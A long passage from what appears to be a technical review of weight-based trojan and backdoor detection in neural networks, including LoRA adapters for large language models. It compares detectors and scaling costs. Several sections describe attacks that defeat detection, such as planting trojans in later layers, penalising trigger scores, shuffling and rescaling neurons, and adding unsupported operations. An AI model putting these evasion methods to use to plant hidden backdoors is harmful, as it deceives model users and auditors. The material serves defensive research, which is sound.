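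The encoder's averaging could make trojans harder to detect. In GPT-2 Small, each stream coordinate receives messages from every block, and a message from a feed-forward matrix is an average over 3,072 neurons. A change to a few neurons would have little effect on that average unless the encoder had learned to give those neurons unusually large vectors. In the experiments with transformers, the final prediction also came from an average that weighted every interface equally. For GPT-2 Small, attention heads would account for 288 of the 301 interfaces, and so 96% of this average, although two thirds of the coordinates are feed-forward neurons.

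### Predicting errors in unfamiliar architectures

On the stored-image tasks, the encoder classified digits with 98.2% accuracy and clothing with 85.3%, compared with 97.3% and 80.8% for the best earlier methods. It also used the activations from 64 learned probes, as did the best result of Kofinas and colleagues. It scored 0.933 at ranking small image classifiers by accuracy, slightly below the best published result of 0.941.

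Within each of these tasks, all the input networks have the same architecture. To test transfer between architectures, Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The models cover 100 architectures, with 0.11 to 9.1 million parameters, 2 to 6 blocks and 2 to 16 heads per block. They trained each architecture 12 times, once for each combination of four amounts of data and three learning rates.

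The encoder had to predict each model's average loss on 20 groups of classes for clean, blurred and noisy images, which makes 60 losses per model. For the main score, Kozyra and Bronstein averaged each model's 60 losses and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the predictions ranked the 12 models of each architecture. They then averaged τ over architectures. No test architecture appeared in training.

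The main comparison used only 43 architectures for training, the largest with 2.1 million parameters, so that it could include methods with high memory use. One test set had seven new architectures that all the methods could process, and the other had eight larger ones with 2.8 to 9.1 million parameters.

| Method | Parameters | τ, new architectures | τ, larger architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Weight Encoder, large | 3.5 million | 0.80 | 0.75 |
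| Universal Weight Encoder, small | 73,000 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Kofinas graph, averaging all nodes | 0.10 million | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Kofinas graph, output nodes only | 0.20 million | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Lim graph | 0.19 million | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Transformer-NFN | 1.18 billion | 0.34 | – |
| Kofinas graph, attention between neurons | 72,000 | 0.22 | – |

A τ of 0.80 means that the encoder put 90% of pairs in the right order, compared with 77% for the best baseline. On the larger architectures, the figures were 88% and 79%. The encoder's lead was smaller when the methods trained on 70 architectures, including larger ones, with a τ of 0.78 against 0.70 for the best baseline, though this was on a different test set.

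Kozyra and Bronstein trained each configuration only once, and seven test architectures give just 462 pairs to rank. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a lead as large as the one in the main comparison. A more serious limitation is that the baselines did not include simple weight statistics or sorted weights, which in earlier zoos predicted accuracy almost as well as the best equivariant networks. As in Transformer-NFN's zoo, the models also differ in training settings that affect all their weights, so the task is probably easier than trojan detection.

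The researchers removed parts of the small encoder to see what its score depended on. The codes in the table give the encoder each weight's operation type and its depth in the model.

| Version | τ, new architectures | τ, larger architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Without codes | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Without global attention | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Without either | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The encoder beat the older neuron graphs with global attention but did worse than the best of them without it. Removing global attention also removed a quarter of the encoder's parameters, but that can't explain much of the drop, since the large encoder has 48 times as many parameters as the small one and scores only 0.09 higher. Global attention might also help trojan detection if the evidence lies in several blocks.

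### Memory for larger input networks

The table shows the GPU memory needed for one training step on a single transformer, in GiB (about 1.07 billion bytes). The first three methods have about 0.2 million parameters each, and the Transformer-NFN entry is for the smallest version that Kozyra and Bronstein tried.

| Input transformer | Universal Weight Encoder | Kofinas graph | Lim graph | Transformer-NFN |
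|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 0.57 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 million parameters | 1.4 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 million parameters | 3.8 | 20.6 | 37.8 | 37.0 |

Most of the memory saving over the neuron graphs probably comes from using shorter vectors for each weight. In this test, the encoder stored 16 numbers per weight, while the Kofinas graph used 45 and the Lim graph 66. Transformer-NFN needs so much memory because its parameter count grows with the cube of the input network's width.

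Scaling up the encoder takes little extra memory for the same reason, since most of its extra capacity goes into the coordinates, which are far fewer than the weights. A version with nine times as many parameters needed 4.9 GiB for the 10-million-parameter transformer, while the equivalent Kofinas graph needed 65.6 GiB.

The researchers then tested complete models on one 80 GB GPU. With four numbers per weight, the encoder completed training steps on GPT-2 Small and Medium and on two vision transformers with 87 and 304 million parameters. A step took 23 seconds on GPT-2 Small and 61 seconds on GPT-2 Medium. Both neuron graphs ran out of memory on all four models, even when making predictions without training.

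All the input networks in these memory tests had random weights, and the training targets were artificial. The results show that the computation fits on the GPU, but they don't measure how accurate the encoder's predictions would be on large trained models. The largest trained model in the zoo has 9.1 million parameters, about one fortieth the size of GPT-2 Medium. The version that could train on GPT-2 Medium stored only four numbers per weight, while every version with a reported accuracy stored at least 16. With 16 numbers per weight, GPT-2 Small was the largest language model on which the encoder could complete a training step.

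The encoder is also slow. On the zoo's models, a training step took about 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for the Kofinas graph. The encoder takes longer because it runs many small operations that use the GPU inefficiently.

### An estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model

Memory use grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of weights. With four numbers per weight, a training step used 22.27 GiB for GPT-2 Small and 63.75 GiB for GPT-2 Medium, or 0.179 and 0.180 GiB per million parameters. If this trend continues, a model with 7 billion parameters would need 7,000 / 354.8 = 19.7 times as much memory as GPT-2 Medium. With 16 numbers per weight, the only training-step measurement is for GPT-2 Small, and the same extrapolation gives 7,000 / 124.4 = 56.3 times that model's memory.

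| Task | Numbers per weight | Measured memory | Estimate for 7 billion parameters | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 4 | 14.37 GiB (Medium) | 283 GiB | 4 |
| Prediction | 16 | 45.31 GiB (Medium) | 894 GiB | 12 |
| Training step | 4 | 63.75 GiB (Medium) | 1,258 GiB | 17 |
| Training step | 16 | 51.00 GiB (Small) | 2,869 GiB | 39 |

The last column assumes that each GPU has 75 GiB of usable memory, the limit in the experiments, and that the work can be divided evenly. Lower-precision arithmetic might roughly halve these figures.

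The interface graph would stay small. A model with 32 blocks of 32 heads has 1 + 32 × 65 = 2,081 interfaces, fewer than GPT-2 XL. The vectors stored for individual weights use almost all the memory.

Time would also be a problem. If training time also grows in proportion to model size, one step would take 61.4 × 19.7 seconds, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. Training on 200 models for 100 passes, the number used for the zoo, would take 20,000 steps, or about 280 GPU-days. Seventeen GPUs sharing the work perfectly would need about 16 days. A well-funded laboratory could afford this training, but it would also need 200 suitable clean and trojaned models. Checking one suspect model with a trained detector would take only about three minutes of GPU time.

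### What the compiler rejects

The compiler would reject most current models of this size because it has no rule for rotary position embeddings. The rule may be simple to add. If every pair of query-key coordinates rotates at its own speed, any reordering of the coordinates changes the function, so the compiler could treat each head's query-key interface as fixed.

It also doesn't support cross-attention, recurrent networks, mixture-of-experts routing or most attention masks, though it has a special rule for GPT-2's. Its standard attention rule requires queries, keys and values of equal width, which excludes grouped-query attention, and its list of normalisation layers doesn't include RMSNorm. It supports shared weights only in certain patterns, such as GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

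The compiler stops when it encounters something it doesn't support. For a security tool, this is better than silently applying the wrong symmetry, but an attacker could avoid inspection by adding an unsupported operation that does nothing.

### Reading the weights in windows

Another way to handle large models is to read a small part of the weights at a time. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) describes one such system, SANE. It cuts each weight matrix into short pieces, treats them as tokens, and gives a transformer a window of consecutive tokens. The transformer learns to compress and reconstruct the window without labels. Memory use depends on the length of the window instead of the size of the model.

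SANE has no built-in symmetry, so Schürholt and colleagues align every model to a reference model and train the encoder to give similar descriptions to the aligned model and a reordered copy. They describe a whole model by averaging the encoder's output over all the model's tokens. From this average, they use a linear model to predict properties such as accuracy.

SANE was tested on ResNet-18 image classifiers with about 12 million parameters each. The table compares it with simple weight statistics on the ResNet-18s trained on Tiny-ImageNet and on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The scores are R², and the generalisation gap is the difference in accuracy between training and test images.

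| Input networks | Property | Weight statistics | SANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Test accuracy | 0.802 | 0.795 |
| ResNet-18 | Generalisation gap | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Small convolutional networks | Test accuracy | 0.965 | 0.885 |
| Small convolutional networks | Generalisation gap | 0.909 | 0.772 |

SANE matched the statistics on the larger models and did worse on the small ones. Its learned features therefore offered no advantage for prediction here, although SANE can also generate new weights, which the statistics can't.

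The encoder could miss trojans for two reasons. In a large model, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights usually fall in different windows, so the encoder can't process them together. Averaging over tokens can also hide a local change. A ResNet-18 has about 50,000 tokens, so a trojan confined to 50 of them would affect only a thousandth of the tokens being averaged. A detector could reduce the second problem by keeping the most unusual windows instead of averaging them all.

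*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (Falk, Schürholt and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 2,000 vision models downloaded from Hugging Face. The models have 171 billion weights in total, and the largest have 1.3 billion parameters, almost four times as many as GPT-2 Medium. Many of the models have little or no documentation, and about 42% are transformers. A single encoder processed them all, and the experiments ran on one GPU.

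Falk and colleagues made this possible by packing the weights into tokens with less padding and replacing SANE's learned position codes with fixed ones that work at any length. They also rescaled each token's reconstruction error so that layers with large weights would not dominate training. Their encoder often did better than ones trained on laboratory zoos, and it could generate weights for more than 30 combinations of architecture and dataset. These tests mainly measured weight generation, so they give little indication of how well the encoder would distinguish clean models from trojaned ones.

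Training on public models could still help with the shortage of labelled examples. A defender could train an encoder on thousands of unlabelled models, then use a few hundred clean and trojaned ones to train a small classifier on its output. Neither group tried this with trojans. Some of the public models might contain trojans, but that matters less when the encoder learns only to reconstruct weights.

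### Training on narrow models and testing on wide ones

Building a detector for large models would take much less compute if the detector could learn from small ones. In *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) studied how to make graph networks work on input networks much wider than those in their training data. The input networks either stored images or were small convolutional classifiers, and none were transformers or contained trojans.

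Networks of different widths can compute the same function. If we replace neurons A and B in the small network with two copies of each and halve the outgoing weights, the output at the input (1, 1) is still 2·3 + 2·3 + 2.5·2 + 2.5·2 = 22. A graph network that adds up some function of the weights, such as their squares, will usually give the two versions different scores.

| | Original | Each neuron copied |
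|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights | 4, 5 | 2, 2, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Sum of squares | 41 | 20.5 |
| Weights multiplied by the number of inputs | 8, 10 | 8, 8, 10, 10 |
| Mean of squares after this change | 82 | 82 |

The difference disappears when the graph network multiplies each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, averages messages instead of adding them, and averages over each layer separately at the end. The Universal Weight Encoder already uses averages but doesn't rescale the weights.

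The outgoing weights of the two copies of A can also be unequal, since 1 and 3 have the same effect as 2 and 2. With 1 and 3, the mean of squares would be 90 instead of 82. To handle this, Ma and colleagues built a stricter version in which a weight can only multiply the features of the neuron it comes from. The two copies of A have the same features, so their contributions add up to four times those features, however the weight is divided.

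This stricter version might suit trojans spread over many small weight changes, because it adds up their effects on a neuron. But the detector would still need to learn features that pick out the right inputs, and nobody has tested this.

Ma and colleagues trained the detectors on networks of one width and tested them on wider ones, each trained from its own random start. For the networks that stored digits, the width increased from 24 to 1,024, which raised the parameter count from about 700 to just over a million. For the convolutional classifiers, the width increased from 16 to 512 channels. On every dataset, the three changes improved the results on wide networks, and the stricter version improved them further.

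Results were also much better when the wide input networks were trained with the maximal-update parameterisation (μP), which adjusts initial weights and learning rates so that networks of different widths learn in similar ways. With μP, the stricter version's scores stayed almost constant across widths, and Ma and colleagues proved that this should happen under certain conditions. With PyTorch's default settings, scores fell as width increased.

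A network can still rank models well when its predictions are badly wrong. On CIFAR-10 classifiers with 512 channels trained under μP, one unmodified graph network ranked the models by accuracy with a τ of 0.76, but its R² was −1.45, far worse than always guessing the average accuracy. With the three changes, τ stayed at 0.76 and R² rose to 0.71. Similarly, a trojan detector's AUC could stay high on wide models after its threshold had stopped working.

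A defender can't choose how a suspect model was trained, so downloaded models may not meet the conditions for the best results. The method also covers only changes in width, while larger language models are usually deeper too. For example, GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks and GPT-2 Medium has 24.

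## Weight-based detectors on large language models

Reading every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model would take several GPUs, even with the Universal Weight Encoder. The trojan detectors that have worked on language models of this size read only what fine-tuning changed. They rely on a known base model, which also fixes the order of the neurons and heads. None of them uses a permutation-equivariant network.

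### The closest tests on trojaned transformers

No published study appears to have tested an equivariant weight-space network on trojaned transformers. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* comes closest. It starts from a graph with a node for every neuron, then merges the nodes of each layer, attention head or block into one, in a way that doesn't depend on the neurons' order. Most of the processing can then take place on a small graph whose size depends on the input network's depth and not its width. The paper covers backdoor detection only in ResNet-18 image classifiers, which have no attention layers. It also covers vision transformers with up to 86 million parameters, but none of them are backdoored.

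In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested a learned detector without built-in permutation symmetry on trojaned transformers. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about the weights of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. The language model receives each row of a weight matrix as a token, labeled with the matrix it comes from. They trained it on roughly 4,400 models that contained no trojans, only deliberate harmless defects, such as one token having too much influence. On 100 new models, half of them trojaned, it reached an AUC of 0.93 for a standard trojan that works through the attention layer, and 0.81 for a mixture of four kinds. On the faintest trojans in the mixture, it had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.45 for a hand-built statistic of the value and output matrices.

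A large enough network can evidently learn to find trojans in very small transformers without using symmetry. But this one had more than a million times as many parameters as the models it examined. Kabra and colleagues expect feeding whole weight matrices to a language model to become impractical beyond a few million parameters.

### Why adapters are easier to check

People often fine-tune a large language model with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and share only the adapter. For an n × m weight matrix W, the adapter supplies an n × r matrix B and an r × m matrix A, and the fine-tuned model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank r is 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

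The factors have a general-linear symmetry of their own. For any invertible r by r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA,

so an adapter can store the same update in infinitely many ways. Suppose B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (2, 0). Their product has the rows (6, 0) and (8, 0), and its only nonzero singular value is 10. Doubling B and halving A gives the column (6, 8) and the row (1, 0), with the same product and the same singular value. A detector that reads flattened factors receives different numbers for these two adapters, whereas one that reads BA or its singular values receives the same ones.

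The singular values also require little computation. A QR decomposition reduces each factor to an r by r matrix, and the product of these two matrices has the same nonzero singular values as BA. For an adapter of rank 16, the detector works with a 16 by 16 matrix however wide the language model is.

Neuron order is hardly a problem for adapters, because the rows and columns of BA follow the coordinates of W, and the user takes W from the public base model. If an attacker shuffled the rows of BA, the update would apply to the wrong neurons and the trojan would probably stop working.

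The attacker still has a little freedom, because some ways of rewriting a model without changing its behaviour are low-rank changes. For example, doubling one query coordinate in an attention head and halving the matching key coordinate changes the query and key weight matrices by a rank-1 matrix each. (With rotary position embeddings, the attacker must scale a pair of coordinates together, which takes rank 2.) An attacker who can adapt both queries and keys could add this change to the adapter without affecting the model's behaviour. This would alter the singular values, possibly by much more than the trojan does.

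### An equivariant network for adapters

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, built GL-net, a network that respects the symmetry of the LoRA factors B and A. They proved that every linear equivariant layer multiplies B on the left by a learned matrix Φ and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψ. Transformer-NFN treats query matrices the same way. GL-net uses these layers to shrink each factor to about 32 rows or columns, then multiplies the factors together, which removes R. It passes the 32 by 32 result to an ordinary neural network.

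Putterman and colleagues also derived an equivariant nonlinearity, but they often found that one linear layer was enough. In that case GL-net uses ΦBAΨ, a compressed version of the product BA. Φ and Ψ have separate coefficients for every coordinate of the base model, so GL-net is not equivariant to neuron order and relies on all the adapters having the same base model.

None of the tasks involved trojans. One collection had 2,000 adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2, each fine-tuned on science questions from a random subset of 19 sources. Another had 2,046 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned on photographs from some of ten classes. The table compares GL-net with ordinary networks that received the same adapters in other forms.

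| Input | Qwen2: which sources | Qwen2: accuracy on a science test (R²) | Images: which classes | Images: how many classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened factors | 51.6% | 0.107 | 49.6% | 20.9% |
| Factors aligned to a template | 55.0% | 0.965 | 87.8% | 35.2% |
| Singular values of BA | 55.1% | 0.983 | 65.6% | 73.1% |
| All entries of BA | 62.5% | 0.981 | 88.9% | 31.6% |
| GL-net | 60.5% | 0.987 | 90.4% | 46.8% |

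Flattened factors gave poor results on every task, so accounting for the symmetry matters a great deal. The method of accounting for it seems to matter less, since GL-net did about as well on the language model as a plain network given the full product.

Singular values were the best input for counting the image classes but much worse than GL-net for identifying them. They measure how strong an update is and how many directions it uses, but not which directions those are. For example, replacing B by −B reverses the update but leaves every singular value unchanged. A trojan detector based on singular values can therefore succeed only if trojans affect an update's strength or the number of directions it uses.

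GL-net's main advantage over processing the full product BA is that it needs less time and memory. Putterman and colleagues timed it on adapters for models with up to 175 billion parameters, assuming rank 4 and one adapted attention matrix per layer. GL-net processed each adapter in seconds at most, whereas the network that read every entry of BA ran out of memory on the largest models. After training only on rank-4 adapters, GL-net also worked well at ranks up to 32 and lost accuracy mainly at rank 1.

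Tran, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* that strict equivariance makes weight-space networks sparse and less expressive, and they propose a relaxed form for several architectures, including transformers. Trojan detectors for adapters have instead used the simpler inputs from the table. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a detector that feeds the entries of BA to a convolutional network, and introduces PADBench, a large collection of clean and backdoored adapters. Two groups introduced detectors in 2026 that use singular values, but neither compared its results with GL-net's.

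### Perfect scores from twenty features

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe each adapter by 20 numbers. They take the updates to the query, key, value and output matrices of one layer and compute five features for each:

- the largest singular value;
- the Frobenius norm;
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them;
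- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

None of these features depends on the choice of factors or the order of the coordinates. Logistic regression then classifies the adapter.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they used 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters to fit the detector and choose its threshold, and tested it on another 50 of each. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the training data. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

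A classifier that uses 20 features and hundreds of adapters is much less likely to overfit than one that chooses 1,000 weights from millions. But 50 correct results out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%. If 6% of clean adapters raised false alarms, a platform that screened 10,000 of them would have to investigate 600.

A bigger concern is that the test data was very similar to the training data. The test adapters contained the same two kinds of trigger at the same poisoning rates, and their clean training data came from sources already used for the detector's training adapters. In the main experiments, the detector also read the layer where the adapters had been applied.

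Which features are useful may depend on how the attacker trains the adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the Frobenius norm was the weakest of their five features, with an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.61 when used alone. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), however, reports that simple norms of BA perfectly separated clean and trojaned adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

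### Attacks left out of training

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested detectors on attacks they had not been trained on. Their own detector also uses singular values and logistic regression, but it describes each attention head separately. For each head, it takes the query update, the value update and the sum of the two, and summarises each by its eight largest singular values and eight other statistics, such as entropy and kurtosis. This gives 49,152 numbers for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and the method selects the most useful of them.

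These numbers don't depend on the choice of factors, but they are listed in a fixed order of layers and heads. Like GL-net, the detector relies on head 5 meaning the same thing in every adapter, which the shared base model guarantees.

PADBench has 13,300 adapters for five base models. In one experiment, Pitzalis and colleagues used Llama-2-7B adapters that classify news articles. The attacks used four kinds of trigger: an inserted sentence, rare words, a sentence structure and a writing style. They trained each detector on three of the attacks and tested it on the fourth. The last column is for an older version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which uses five features for a whole layer instead of five for each matrix.

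| Attack left out | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five features from one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare words | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Order-free features did better than a network that learns from the full matrices, as they had on TrojAI's PDF classifiers. PEFTGuard was at a disadvantage, though, because its training stopped after 24 hours, before it had completed three passes through the data. Each adapter took up about 4 GiB in the format PEFTGuard requires. The features for all 850 training adapters took up only 164 MiB, and Z-PEFT finished training in about half an hour.

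Poor generalisation does not fully explain the five-feature detector's low scores, because it scored only 0.41 to 0.64 on three of the attacks even when it was trained on the same attack. PADBench adapters cover only queries and values, and the trojan may leave little trace in the one layer that this detector reads. The 20-feature version might do better, but its perfect scores came from a different set of adapters, so they are weak evidence of how it would do on these.

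Z-PEFT's results show most clearly that a test on familiar attacks can be misleading. Its AUC was 0.999 when the training and test adapters came from the same mixture of attacks, datasets and adapter types. When Pitzalis and colleagues removed one of these attacks, Alpaca, from the training data, the AUC on that attack fell from 1.00 to 0.64. Leaving out AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training, lowered the AUC on it from 1.00 to 0.26, which means that the detector usually gave clean AdaLoRA adapters higher scores than trojaned ones. Leaving out a particular rank made little difference, and the AUC was at least 0.96 in every case.

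As in TrojAI's round 13, symmetry is probably not the obstacle, because the choice of factors doesn't affect any of these detectors and every adapter has the same neuron order.

### Reading the trigger without labelled models

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a detection method that needs no trojaned training examples. Its author, Khilar, assumes that the defender has the base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it. The method looks for a token to which the suspect model's early layers have become unusually sensitive.

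The first step, reference subtraction, gives the difference ΔW between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in one of the clean models. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar runs the base model on a few neutral phrases ending in k and records the vector xₖ that reaches the matrix. The raw score is the length of ΔWxₖ, averaged over the matrices that read from the residual stream at one point in the network. A high score means fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.

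Raw scores are not enough, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean models had raw scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for pairs of clean models and standardises each token separately:

z(k) = (raw score − mean for clean pairs) / standard deviation for clean pairs.

Suppose two tokens have raw scores of 9 and 5. If their averages among clean models are 8.5 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, their standardised scores are 1 and 6. The second token is therefore more suspicious, despite its lower raw score. The method ranks tokens by their highest standardised score across layers 0 to 8 and returns the top token that is alphabetic and at least three characters long.

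Khilar trained models to give in to a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For that phrase, the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2 Medium. Khilar fixed the rules before running these tests, but the 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases.

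The method fails against two attackers who know how it works. One leaves layers 0 to 12 untrained, plants the trojan in later layers and fills the untrained layers with weight changes of a normal size. Against this attacker, the method found the trigger in none of 16 models. When the filler was random noise, the trojan still worked every time. The other adds a training penalty that keeps the trigger's raw score low. This defeated the method at every penalty strength tested without weakening the trojan, although the trigger still ranked first at some point in each network.

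It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Khilar did not test the standardised score above 0.5 billion parameters, and at 1.5 billion tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th. The paper also cites a weight-based adapter detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one, so a good result on a small model does not guarantee one on a large model. Size alone can't explain that drop, since Z-PEFT scored 0.998 on familiar attacks against Llama-2-13B.

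### What shuffling does to a large model

Khilar's raw score does not depend on neuron order as long as the suspect and reference models share the same order, because rearranging a vector's entries does not change its length. But shuffling only the suspect's neurons, which Khilar did not test, would corrupt ΔW, as it would any subtraction of reference weights.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested weight-based methods on Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to mention whales whenever a prompt contained the string «DEPLOY-7». The methods subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, find the directions that the changed matrices write most strongly into the residual stream, and translate these into a ranked list of words. The best method uses a "lens", a matrix that estimates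 how later layers will transform each direction.

The researchers then permuted the hidden units, rescaled them by powers of two and adjusted the connected matrices to match, which left the model's function exactly the same. The table shows the highest rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 candidates.

| What the method compares with the base model | Original order | Shuffled and rescaled |
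|---|---|---|
| Weights | 28 | 2,032 |
| Weights, with the best lens | 1 | 101 |
| Activations, with the same lens | 2 | 2 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 1 |

The experiment covers one backdoor, and the ranking is not a detector, because a real auditor would not know to look for whales. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can hide a trojan in a large language model from a weight-based method without degrading the model. Output comparison failed when Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the backdoored model to avoid whale words on ordinary prompts. Its highest-ranked whale word came 8,582nd, while the best weight-based method still ranked one first.

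Matching each neuron to its counterpart in the base model would probably undo the shuffling without an equivariant network. Khilar found that a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their norm. After a change that small, the cosine similarity between a neuron's incoming weights before and after fine-tuning would differ from 1 by less than one millionth. Rescaling the weights by a positive number doesn't change the similarity.

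Attention heads need an extra step if the attacker has also changed their bases. If Q is a head's query matrix in the base model and Q′ is the one in the suspect model, the defender can use least squares to estimate the matrix M that brings QM closest to Q′, then apply M's inverse to Q′. This would remove a small part of the fine-tuning change along with the change of basis. Petrowitsch and colleagues do not report trying either repair, and neither is possible if the base model is private.
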